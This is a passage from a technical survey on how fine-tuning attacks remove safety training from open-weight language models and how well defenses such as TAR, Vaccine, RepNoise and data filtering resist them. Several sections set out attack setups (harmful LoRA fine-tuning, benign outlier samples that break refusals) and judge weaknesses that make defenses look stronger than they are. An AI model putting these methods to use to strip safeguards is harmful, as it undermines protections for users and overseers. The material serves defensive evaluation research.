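The sorting into templates is slightly imprecise. KT-IPA, another of the fifteen, combines information removal with a simulated attack, and the survey's table puts Antibody and AntiDote under different templates than its text does. This hardly affects the argument, because both templates assume a limited attacker.

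### A prediction, not a proof

From these formulas, Zloczower and colleagues argue that every template protects against a finite model of the attacker and that nothing enforces the protection after release. They predict that enough training by the attacker will move the model out of the region the defense was built for. The formulas show that the defense's training guarantees nothing outside that region, but the defense might still work there, because models often generalize beyond the conditions they were trained on. TAR's developers, for example, trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps and found that the model resisted nearly all their 500-step attacks.

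The argument also gives no number of steps, so it applies to every possible safeguard and is almost too easy to accept. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that defenses can at best make this sufficiently burdensome. It is therefore more useful to ask how long a defense lasts than whether it can be undone.

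*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* comes closer to a theorem. Suppose the defender simulates T_train steps of an attack and the real attacker takes T_test steps, at least as many, on the same data and with the same small learning rate η. The defender updates the model with the gradient found at the end of the simulated attack. The ideal update would use the exact gradient of the safety loss after the real attack. Let σ be the relative error, meaning the distance between the two gradients divided by the size of the ideal one. Then

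$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the gradients of the attacker's loss and the safety loss can change, and G limits the size of the first gradient relative to the second.

The second term grows with the gap between the simulated and the real attack, which supports the idea that a short simulation prepares a model badly for a long attack. But this is an upper bound, so the error itself may not grow with the gap. The bound also suggests that matching the attacker's length would only partly help, since the first term grows with T_test even when the gap is zero.

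The defense proposed in that paper, Patcher, simulates many attack steps and saves computation by reusing the result. It records the total change in the weights over one simulated attack, then trains the model to stay safe with that change added for several updates before simulating a new attack. In the developers' tests on a small Qwen model, after full fine-tuning on BeaverTails, harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded 18.2% of the time with Patcher and 56.0% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Longer simulations may therefore provide real resistance, although the attacker still chooses T_test after seeing the result.

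### Seventy-two longer attacks

To test their prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning train against small disturbances. Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack, and SDD ties progress in harmful fine-tuning to damage to the model.

Every attack used LoRA and the same 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Each ran for three passes over the data (3,375 steps with a batch size of eight) at one of three peak learning rates (10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴). The researchers saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced more closely near the start. At each checkpoint, a StrongREJECT judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions from four tests measured general ability. There were 72 defended runs (six defenses on four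 models at three learning rates) and 12 undefended runs.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Vaccine clearly failed on Llama-2. At the highest learning rate, the model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general ability from 0.451 to 0.537.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because it includes any rise, even one of 0.022, and many of the defended models started close to zero. Comparing defended models with the undefended model better shows what a defense achieved. By that standard, all six defenses achieved almost nothing on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate.

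In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, across the same range of training as in the undefended model. This suggests that the delay the paper attributes to most defenses was often short, and that many of them would have looked weak in a test of ordinary length. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these defenses fail against a standard attack than that they work at first and fail only when the attack continues for longer.

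VAA on Zephyr was the exception. This defense uses a trial run of harmful training to find which safety examples the model forgets, then gives more weight to whichever group of examples the model is handling worse. It kept harmfulness low throughout, but the defended model was already much less capable than the original at release. At the highest learning rate, the attack lowered its general ability further, from 0.425 to 0.378, a relative loss of 11%. A 10% limit on capability loss would therefore have excluded the final checkpoint anyway.

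The same defense behaved differently on Qwen3. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, which is no better than guessing. More training made the model less harmful because it made the model less capable overall, so an attacker would have kept an earlier checkpoint.

Zephyr with CTRAP also lost ability, as intended, but the loss was far short of the collapse that a self-destruction defense is supposed to cause. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of 13%. This loss exceeds a 10% limit, so whether the attack counts as a success depends on the limit and on whether an earlier checkpoint was nearly as harmful.

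### What the experiment leaves open

Each run used a single seed, and changing the seed alone had changed the outcome for RepNoise and TAR. The 72 runs come from 24 defended models, each attacked at three learning rates, so they are not independent tests. They all used the same dataset and training objective. After 1,125 steps the model had seen every example, and the remaining two-thirds of the attack repeated them in the same order. An attacker with more data might do better in the same number of steps.

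The attack stopped after three passes, and Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer one. The early checkpoints come from a schedule planned for 3,375 steps, in which the learning rate rose until step 337. An attacker who planned to stop at step 300 would use a shorter schedule and would probably get further by then, so the curves can't be used to estimate the least training an attack needs.

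How the researchers set up the defenses also matters. They chose the settings for four defenses partly by scores on the same 600 questions they later used to measure general ability. They also adapted SAM-unlearning, a method designed to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons, to the different task of preserving refusals.

The experiment's largest gap is its choice of defenses. None of them works by removing information, as RepNoise does, and the two that simulate an attack, Booster and CTRAP, simulate only one step. TAR and an older method, MLAC, simulate longer attacks, but neither was tested. The experiment therefore can't show whether simulating longer attacks makes a defense resist for longer, which Patcher relies on.

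### Steps, examples and claimed resistance

Before these experiments, researchers rarely ran attacks of even a few thousand steps. O'Brien and colleagues listed the longest attack in each of ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to bring out dual-use biological knowledge in models with at least a billion parameters. These attacks ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and half of them ran for fewer than 400. A short run does not always mean careless testing, because some of the researchers were trying to break a defense and had no reason to continue once they had done so. The list also gives the length of each run, not the number of steps the attack needed.

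The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much training took place, because batch sizes differ. Łucki and colleagues (2024) used one example per step in the 3,000-step attack, while Che and colleagues (2025) took only 16 steps but used up to 64 examples in each. The following table shows the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. The survey lists the largest batch and the longest run in each paper separately, so for the earlier papers the product is an upper limit.

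| Attack | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The attack by Łucki and colleagues runs for six times as many steps as those in the revised TAR paper, but it may process less than a twentieth as many examples. A paper needs to report both counts to describe an attack's length, because a step on one example changes the model differently from a step on 128.

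The best-known summary of the field's record, by Casper and colleagues, contrasts claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* with the several hundred *steps* that outside testers measured at best. Hossain and colleagues cite both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger and more exact than it does in the original. Ten thousand examples are 1,250 steps in batches of 8, but only about 156 in batches of 64. A developer who claims resistance to ten thousand examples and an outside tester who measures resistance to several hundred steps might therefore not disagree.

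The finding probably still points in the right direction. The first version of the TAR paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues attacked the same defense and restored most of the suppressed knowledge in 1,000 steps. Casper and colleagues base their judgment on reading the literature and do not pair each claim with a re-test like this. They add that where a defense did withstand longer fine-tuning, the model tended to lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

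### Models that never learned the material

The longest resistance on record comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who removed texts containing harmful knowledge before training began. Most defenses instead suppress that knowledge after a model has learned it. A keyword filter searched the training data for terms connected with biological threats, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the documents the filter had caught. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters, on 550 billion tokens each.

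They then fine-tuned the models for two passes over a collection of papers on dual-use biology, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack twice with LoRA and twice on all the weights. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. The researchers estimated that they were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations for harmful text. When the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

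A plausible explanation is that an attacker can quickly recover knowledge that a model still holds, but has to teach a filtered model from the beginning. However, the filter removed only about half of the model's score above chance on a set of questions chosen because other models could not guess the answers from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.6% and one of the filtered models scored 33.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Even the unfiltered model was weak by current standards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 64.6% on the same questions, so it is uncertain how long the protection would last in a model with more knowledge to rebuild on.

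The result provides little evidence about refusals, the main concern of most defenses discussed so far. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two small models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples of harmful answers in the prompt. They think filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of the training texts, while complying with harmful requests is a more general tendency that a model can learn from almost anywhere in them.

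A model's lack of knowledge also gives no protection when an attacker can supply the missing facts. The filtered models answered questions on hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model in the study withstood such a passage combined with fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost around $100 if each GPU rented for $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The data could be a more serious obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. But nobody has measured how good the data must be for an attack to work. The 10,000-step figure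 also comes from the developers' own attacks, which used a single learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They tuned these attacks but expect that different ones could recover more.

### A different finish line

Later work on filtering used a different test and found much shorter resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical texts from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed. They counted the tokens a filtered model needed to predict new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered one, using the learning rate and schedule that needed the fewest. At every size, models protected only by filtering caught up after just 100,000 to 130,000 tokens, whereas the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used over two thousand times as many.

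The two results are compatible. A model can predict PubMed text fairly well by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, but it needs facts to answer difficult biology questions. The models, subjects and filters also differed, but the comparison shows how much the measured length of resistance depends on what the evaluator counts as a successful attack.

The advantage of filtering over other defenses varies in the same way. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared it with RMU, a common method for suppressing knowledge after training, on models with 1.8 billion parameters. An attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to undo the filtering of whole documents as to undo RMU, and 13 times as many to undo the filtering of individual tokens. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover under every method, relative to the compute used to train them.

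Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step makes the removed medical texts less probable. In their largest model, this raised the number of tokens an attacker needed about twentyfold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million, with almost no loss in general text prediction. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may become more useful in larger models. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens would be about 64 steps with the batches that O'Brien and colleagues used.

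### Scoring the whole course of an attack

Most evaluations test a model before an attack and once more at the end. TamperTest, the benchmark by Dahlgren and Muhamed that multiplies safety by general ability every 100 steps, summarizes everything in between. If TRS(t) is this product at step t, the tamper resistance integral is the area under its curve, divided here by the length of the attack:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\,dt$$

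Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety and capability at each step, then average the products over all T steps. If they averaged safety and capability separately before multiplying, a model could score well by being safe at some steps and capable at others. The formula in the paper omits the division by T, but the published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages.

They motivate the measure with two models that reach the same final state, one after staying safe for 400 steps and the other after failing at step 50. As an invented example, suppose both have a constant capability of 0.6 and their safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when they fail. Their final scores are identical and don't show when each model failed, and an average can hide the drop in safety.

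| | Fails at step 50 | Fails at step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average over 500 steps | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Average over 5,000 steps | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The final score does not show the difference at all. The average over 500 steps does, but in a longer attack most of the curve comes after both models have failed, so they look similar again. Two averages are therefore comparable only if the attacks were equally long.

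An average over time is also an odd summary of what an attacker gets. The 400 steps in which the model was still safe only add to the attacker's compute, and once they have a harmful and capable checkpoint they can keep it. They care about the step at which such a checkpoint first appears, here 50 or 400, which stays the same however long the evaluator continues. Finding that step requires the whole curve, and an evaluator who checks every 100 steps can't distinguish a failure at step 10 from one at step 90.

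Curves also show differences that the time to recovery misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested SGTM, a method that confines unwanted knowledge to certain weights during training so the developer can delete it. The paper compared the SGTM model with filtered models that had equal general knowledge. For about the first 100 steps, the SGTM model relearned the deleted material more slowly than a strictly filtered model, but it reached the level of an ordinary model in about as many steps as a weakly filtered one. An evaluator who stopped at step 100 would have ranked the methods differently from one who waited for full recovery.

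Models don't always decline steadily during an attack, either. Dahlgren and Muhamed found temporary recoveries in several models, similar to the late fall in VAA's harmfulness on Qwen3, so a final score can depend on the step at which the evaluator stopped. Averaging reduces this dependence, but the score still depends on other settings. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size from 8 to 4 on Llama 3.1, its integral fell from 0.314 to 0.292, so by this measure the attack did more damage with the same number of steps and half as many examples.

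## Changing the fine-tuning data and the undefended comparison

Zloczower and colleagues lengthened their attacks but trained on the same BeaverTails examples every time. Few experiments vary the data while holding the rest of the training fixed, and most of those use models without a defense. Those experiments still matter for defenses because every defense gain is measured against an undefended model.

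### How much an undefended score varies

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much a safety score changes when a researcher varies details that seem unimportant. They used LoRA to train two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two sets of 14,624 harmless instructions with answers, Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs. This gave 100 fine-tuned models, and a control experiment added 50. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench that a model fulfilled. They also varied the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks each token; at 0, it always picks the most probable one.

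| What changed | Effect on the harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Seed | A range of up to 0.09, from 0.73 to 0.82 (Llama on Dolly, four epochs) |
| Epochs | Rose or stayed level after the first |
| Temperature, from 0 to 0.7 | Higher on average for Llama, no visible effect for Mistral |
| The model's own answers in place of the dataset's | Much lower |

The temperature effect in Llama was small enough that a researcher using only one seed might have found the opposite effect. Even the same fine-tuned model, tested five times at temperature 0.7, gave noticeably different scores.

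In the control experiment, Llama trained on the same questions but with answers it had generated itself. Harmfulness ended only slightly above its starting point, so most of the damage seems to come from the content of the new answers. However, the paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. Those versions have little refusal training to lose, and part of the rise in harmfulness after training on the new answers may instead come from learning to answer instructions at all, which a model would learn less from its own answers.

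On OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after training on Alpaca. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards. If so, a researcher who tests a defense on such a service has no undefended model to compare it with.

### Seed noise and claimed gains

A range of 0.09 over five seeds is small next to RepNoise's average gain of 0.58 but large next to many other gains. If scores vary normally with standard deviation σ, the range of five runs averages about 2.33σ, so σ here is roughly 0.04. Suppose that defended and undefended scores both vary this much. With n runs of each model, chance alone will produce a difference larger than

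$$d_n \approx 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

only 5% of the time. For σ = 0.04, this is 0.11 with one run of each model and 0.05 with five. The estimate is on the high side, because 0.09 was the widest range in the study.

In the *Antidote* paper's learning-rate sweep, none of the ten gains for RepNoise and Vaccine reached 7 percentage points. Seed noise of this size could account for any of them, including the negative ones. TAR's 8.6-point gain on refusals is harder to judge because it is an average over five attacks, which reduces the noise. The figures come from different tests and models, so the comparison is only rough.

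The released model's safety training also has a random seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made two safety-trained copies of each of 75 base models, changing only the order of the training examples. That order accounted for about 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked across the 150 resulting models, with a 95% interval from 11% to 37%. These models had a billion parameters and were not fine-tuned afterwards. But a defense that replaces or extends safety training also involves a random order, and repeating only the attack doesn't measure the effect of that order.

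### When the effect of the data depends on the method

In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (NDSS 2025), Gong, Ran and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with every combination of five small datasets and seven methods. They ran each combination three times and measured the share of 50 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully. The table gives the average rise in this share, in percentage points, for Llama-2-7B-chat, which started at 2%. Sets A and B are two collections of harmful examples, and prompt-tuning trains only a few artificial tokens placed before the user's text.

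| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, 10 examples | 32 | 6 | −1 |
| Set B, 10 examples | 41 | 89 | 13 |
| Set B, 100 examples | 85 | 86 | 45 |

Under full fine-tuning, the two ten-example sets look about equally harmful, but under LoRA, set A does almost nothing while set B removes nearly all refusals. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA lowered harmfulness by 26 points with set A and raised it by 47 with set B, far more than the variation between repeated runs. An evaluator who tested both methods on one dataset and both datasets under one method could therefore badly mispredict the remaining combination.

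The average for prompt-tuning is 13 points, with a standard deviation of 22. Each question counts for 2 points. The average and standard deviation are consistent with two runs that had no effect and one that had a rise of 38 points.

The choice of model also matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 64% of the questions harmfully before any training, and LoRA raised that share by 15 to 28 points whichever dataset Gong and colleagues used. The learning rate and number of epochs mattered less with 100 examples than with 10, although very high learning rates ruined the model and brought its harmful answers close to zero.

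### Harmless examples that do unequal damage

Harmless datasets also differ in how much they weaken safety, and so do the examples within them. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 examples at a time and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5. After training on random examples from Alpaca and Dolly, the model averaged 1.13 and 1.21, close to its score of 1.18 before training. Outlier examples chosen from the same two datasets raised the average to 3.47 and 3.71, about as high as the 3.55 for openly harmful data.

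Fine-tuning on the random examples weakens safety so little that even a perfect defense would show almost no gain. The chosen examples weaken it enough for a defense to show a large gain, but few customers would upload such a set by accident. They are a better test of security, since an attacker could use them to get past a provider's filter, while the random examples are closer to ordinary use.

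Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did not find such large differences between examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they ranked harmless examples by how strongly an earlier theory predicted they would conflict with safety. Fine-tuning on the highest-ranked, lowest-ranked or random examples weakened refusals to a similar degree, and harmful compliance reached as much as 85.7% after 100 examples. The two studies ranked examples differently and started from different models. Guo and colleagues also did their own safety training, which may have been less durable than Meta's. If almost any fine-tuning could undo it, the choice of examples would make little difference.

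The amount of data also matters. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose filtering the data before a provider fine-tunes the model, to remove the harmless examples most likely to weaken refusals. They measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to DirectHarm4, a collection of harmful prompts.

| Training | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.75% | 12.75% |
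| 1,000 random examples | 36.75% | 37.00% |
| 10,000 random examples | 23.75% | 79.00% |
| The same 10,000, minus the 2,000 judged riskiest | 14.25% | 60.00% |

Alpaca and Dolly appear about equally damaging with 1,000 examples, but with 10,000, one is more than three times as damaging as the other. A paper that used only Alpaca could report that filtering almost restores the original model's safety, even though the filtered model still answers most of the harmful requests when Dolly is used.

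Some of the filter's gain may also come from the smaller dataset. The unfiltered model trained on 10,000 examples and the filtered one on 8,000, so the fairest comparison would be a model trained after removing 2,000 examples at random. Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they do report rival filters that removed the same number of examples. On Alpaca, the weakest of these reached 17.75%, a gain of 6 points compared with DataShield's 9.5.

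### The undefended model as a hidden choice

A paper on a defense usually describes the defense's settings in detail and gives the undefended model whatever settings earlier work used. If those settings are poor, the defense can get credit for an improvement that better ordinary training would also have produced. For protection against accidents, the gain splits into two parts:

$$f(M_{\text{usual}}) - f(M^*) = \big[f(M_{\text{usual}}) - f(M_{\text{tuned}})\big] + \big[f(M_{\text{tuned}}) - f(M^*)\big]$$

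Here M_usual is the undefended model after fine-tuning with the usual settings, M_tuned is the undefended model after fine-tuning with well-chosen settings, M\* is the defended model after fine-tuning, and f is harmfulness. Only the second bracket measures what the defense adds.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, measured both parts. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Dolly with settings from earlier work, then searched over learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (how many batches are combined before each update). They compared the results with three methods that act during fine-tuning. Rehearsal mixes safety examples into the data, A-GEM uses safety examples to block updates that would increase the safety loss, and their own method averages the weights during training. They counted a response as unsafe if it contained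 none of the refusal phrases on a list, and they used MT-Bench to score general instruction following from 1 to 10.

| Fine-tuning on Dolly | Unsafe answers | MT-Bench | Gain over usual settings | Gain over tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | | |
| Tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 | 11.3 | |
| Rehearsal | 4.81% | 4.30 | 11.2 | −0.2 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 | 13.3 | 1.9 |
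| A-GEM | 0.58% | 3.81 | 15.4 | 4.0 |

Rehearsal seems to prevent more than two-thirds of unsafe answers when the undefended model is trained with the usual settings, but it makes almost no difference when that model's settings are tuned. The rates are then 4.62% and 4.81%, a difference of one answer on a test of 520 requests. The gain from weight averaging also shrinks, from 13.3 percentage points to 1.9. Switching to LoRA alone reduced unsafe answers to 3.72%, so comparing a defended LoRA model with an undefended fully fine-tuned one would make a useless defense look good.

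Better settings don't replace every defense. A-GEM still led to fewer unsafe answers than tuning did, though it made the models somewhat less useful. A Qwen model gave unsafe answers 13.27% of the time with tuned settings and 2.50% with A-GEM, while a Phi model's rates were 18.27% and 4.62%. On requests written as jailbreaks, tuning Llama's settings only lowered unsafe answers from 57.5% to 48.9%. Training on ORCA, another set of instructions, caused almost no unsafe answers even with ordinary settings, which left little for tuning or a defense to improve.

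The tuned model also had an advantage, since Kim and colleagues report no equivalent search of settings for rehearsal or A-GEM. They also don't report the spread between seeds. If they chose the best settings using the same 520 requests that appear in the results, the 4.62% figure is somewhat too low.

This argument applies to accidents, where the user has good reason to choose gentle settings. In one test, a model fine-tuned on ten examples that train it to obey gave unsafe answers 45.77% of the time with ordinary settings and 0% with tuned ones. An attacker would keep the ordinary settings, so a security test needs to measure the undefended model at its most harmful. Poor attack settings for that model can make a defense look worse than it is.

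In both cases, each side should get the same amount of tuning. After tuning a defense, Hossain and colleagues search again for attacks on the defended model.

### Failures on similar data and on different data

How much a failure on new data proves depends on how far those data differ from the ones used to build the defense.

| Data used in the test | What a failure contradicts | What it leaves standing |
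|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind of harm, from the same source | Any claim beyond the exact training examples | Very little |
| Harmful examples of another kind or from another source | A claim to resist harmful fine-tuning in general | A claim limited to the original kind |
| Harmless examples | A claim that the harmful information is gone, or that customers can fine-tune safely | A claim limited to harmful data |

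RepNoise passed the test on new examples from the same source but failed on HEx-PHI and after benign fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights can choose the fine-tuning data, so a defense that works against only one kind provides little security.

A defense can fail against one kind of training and work against another. Gong and colleagues applied DINM, a method that edits harmful knowledge out of a model before release, to Llama-2-7B-chat. After LoRA training on ten harmful questions with answers, the edited model answered 91% of the test questions harmfully, the same rate as the unedited model. A different attack, which uses harmful requests without harmful answers, reached 83% on the unedited model at its best settings but only 27% on the edited one. The paper lists separate settings for attacks on edited models, so the comparisons may not be exact.

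They also tested a repair that trains the model on 1,000 instructions with safe answers after fine-tuning. It lowered the rate of harmful answers from 90% to 64% in the model fine-tuned on the ten harmful examples, but raised it from 10% to 63% in the model fine-tuned on harmless math problems. The repair seems to have moved both models to roughly the same level. Researchers who tested it only after an attack would report a gain of 26 points, and a provider that then applied it to every customer's model would make most of them much less safe.

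### From undefended models to defenses

It is tempting to assume that if the choice of data changes the undefended score by 50 points, it makes the defense gain equally uncertain. But the gain G is a difference, and its variance across datasets is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(M)\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(M^*)\big) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(M), f(M^*)\big)$$

where f(M) and f(M\*) are the harmfulness of the undefended and defended models after training on the same data. A damaging dataset tends to raise both scores, so the covariance is positive and part of the variation cancels. In the DataShield results, moving from Alpaca to Dolly raised the undefended score by 55 points but changed the gain by only 9.5, from 9.5 to 19.

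Differences between seeds cancel out less, because an evaluator can infer little about the defended model's run from a run that happens to damage the undefended model. A defense can also change how much results vary between seeds. In the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR, some seeds broke the defended model while others did not, a much wider spread than the 0.09 that Fraser and colleagues found. Their experiments can therefore show that a single run is too few, but not how many runs a particular defense needs. To find that out, researchers have to train the defended and undefended models on the same several datasets, with several seeds for each.

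## Changing the judge and the metric

Using several datasets and seeds makes the estimate of a defense's gain more precise, but it can't correct for a judge that makes different errors on the defended and undefended models. A defense may change the style of a model's answers as well as their content. If the new style makes the judge miss more of the defended model's harmful answers, the paper will report a gain even when both models are equally harmful.

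### What each kind of judge counts as harm

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Kim and colleagues used such a rule to compare fine-tuning settings. The rule takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it checks nothing else in the answer.

A trained classifier's definition of harm depends on the labeled answers its developers fine-tuned it on. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses two classifiers to evaluate the same fine-tuned Llama models. Llama Guard flags content in hazard categories such as crime, defamation and privacy violations. The SORRY-Bench classifier, trained on 2,640 hand-labeled examples, checks whether the model did what the user asked. An answer that complies with a harmful request but contains nothing dangerous could therefore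 pass Llama Guard's test and fail SORRY-Bench's.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model that follows a written rubric. Cao and colleagues had a model label each answer as a refusal, a deflection or compliance, and counted only compliance as harmful. The rubric version of StrongREJECT asks whether the model refused (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), and how specific (a) and convincing (b) the answer is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is

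$$\text{score} = (1-r)\times\frac{a+b-2}{8}$$

which is 0 for a refusal and 1 for an answer with the highest marks. Applied as written, the definitions would treat the same answers quite differently.

| Answer to a harmful request | Keyword rule | Three-label rubric | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| Safe advice with no refusal phrase | Harmful | Safe | Low |
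| Apology, then full instructions | Safe | Harmful | High |
| Garbled text | Harmful | Safe | Low |
| Fluent but wrong instructions | Harmful | Harmful | High |

Fine-tuning attacks and defenses can both damage a model enough that it produces garbled text. A keyword rule scores this text as harmful, while the two rubrics score it as safe. None of the three methods measures whether the instructions in a response would work.

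The evaluator also has to turn the ratings into a single number. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or a 5 as unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, had human labelers use a similar five-point scale but counted a 3 or higher as harmful. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every answer from the undefended model earns a 5 and every answer from the defended model earns a 3. The same ratings then give a defense gain of 100 percentage points with the first threshold, zero with the second, and 0.5 if the evaluator instead averages the ratings and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

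### How judge errors produce a gain

Let π be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$m = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

In an invented case, the defended and undefended models both answer harmfully 60% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers from either model. It catches 90% of the harmful answers from the undefended model but only 66% of those from the defended one, which writes in a different style. The measured rates are

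$$0.90\times0.6+0.10\times0.4=58\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.66\times0.6+0.10\times0.4=43.6\%$$

so the paper reports a gain of 14.4 points for a defense that does nothing. More test questions, seeds or datasets would only make this wrong figure more precise.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first equation for the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

This gives (0.58 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 60% for the undefended model and (0.436 − 0.10)/(0.66 − 0.10) = 60% for the defended one, so the gain disappears. But the correction needs separate error rates for each model. If the evaluator measured the judge's errors only on the undefended model and used them for both, the defended model's corrected rate would be 42%, and the false gain would grow from 14.4 to 18 points.

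When the error rates are the same for both models, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by s − f, so the judge understates it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which compares safety training methods, uses this argument to call its reported improvements conservative. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had called a harmful answer safe. With 112 harmful and 88 safe answers, s is 88% and f is 1%, so the measured gap between two methods would be about 87% of the true one. The argument holds if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers under every method, but we can't tell from the overall agreement rate whether it does.

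### Style alone can change the error rates

The drop from 90% to 66% in the invented case is as large as the biggest change that Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* when they changed only the style of the answers. They had a language model rewrite 100 human-labeled answers, half of them harmful, as bulleted lists, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. They then ran four trained judges on every version.

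The story style had the largest effect. The first four columns of numbers below are measurements. The last is calculated with the formula for m for a hypothetical comparison in which both models are harmful 60% of the time, but the undefended model writes in the original style and the defended one writes stories.

| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story | False gain, in points |
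|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% | 17.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 14.4 |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 8.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | −3.6 |

A useless defense that changed the style of answers in this way would look good under three judges and slightly harmful under the fourth. The error rates are rough because each comes from 50 answers, so the HarmBench judge's 24-point increase is a difference of 12 answers. Turning answers into stories is also probably a larger change than most defenses cause. Bulleted lists had little effect on any judge and slightly improved accuracy.

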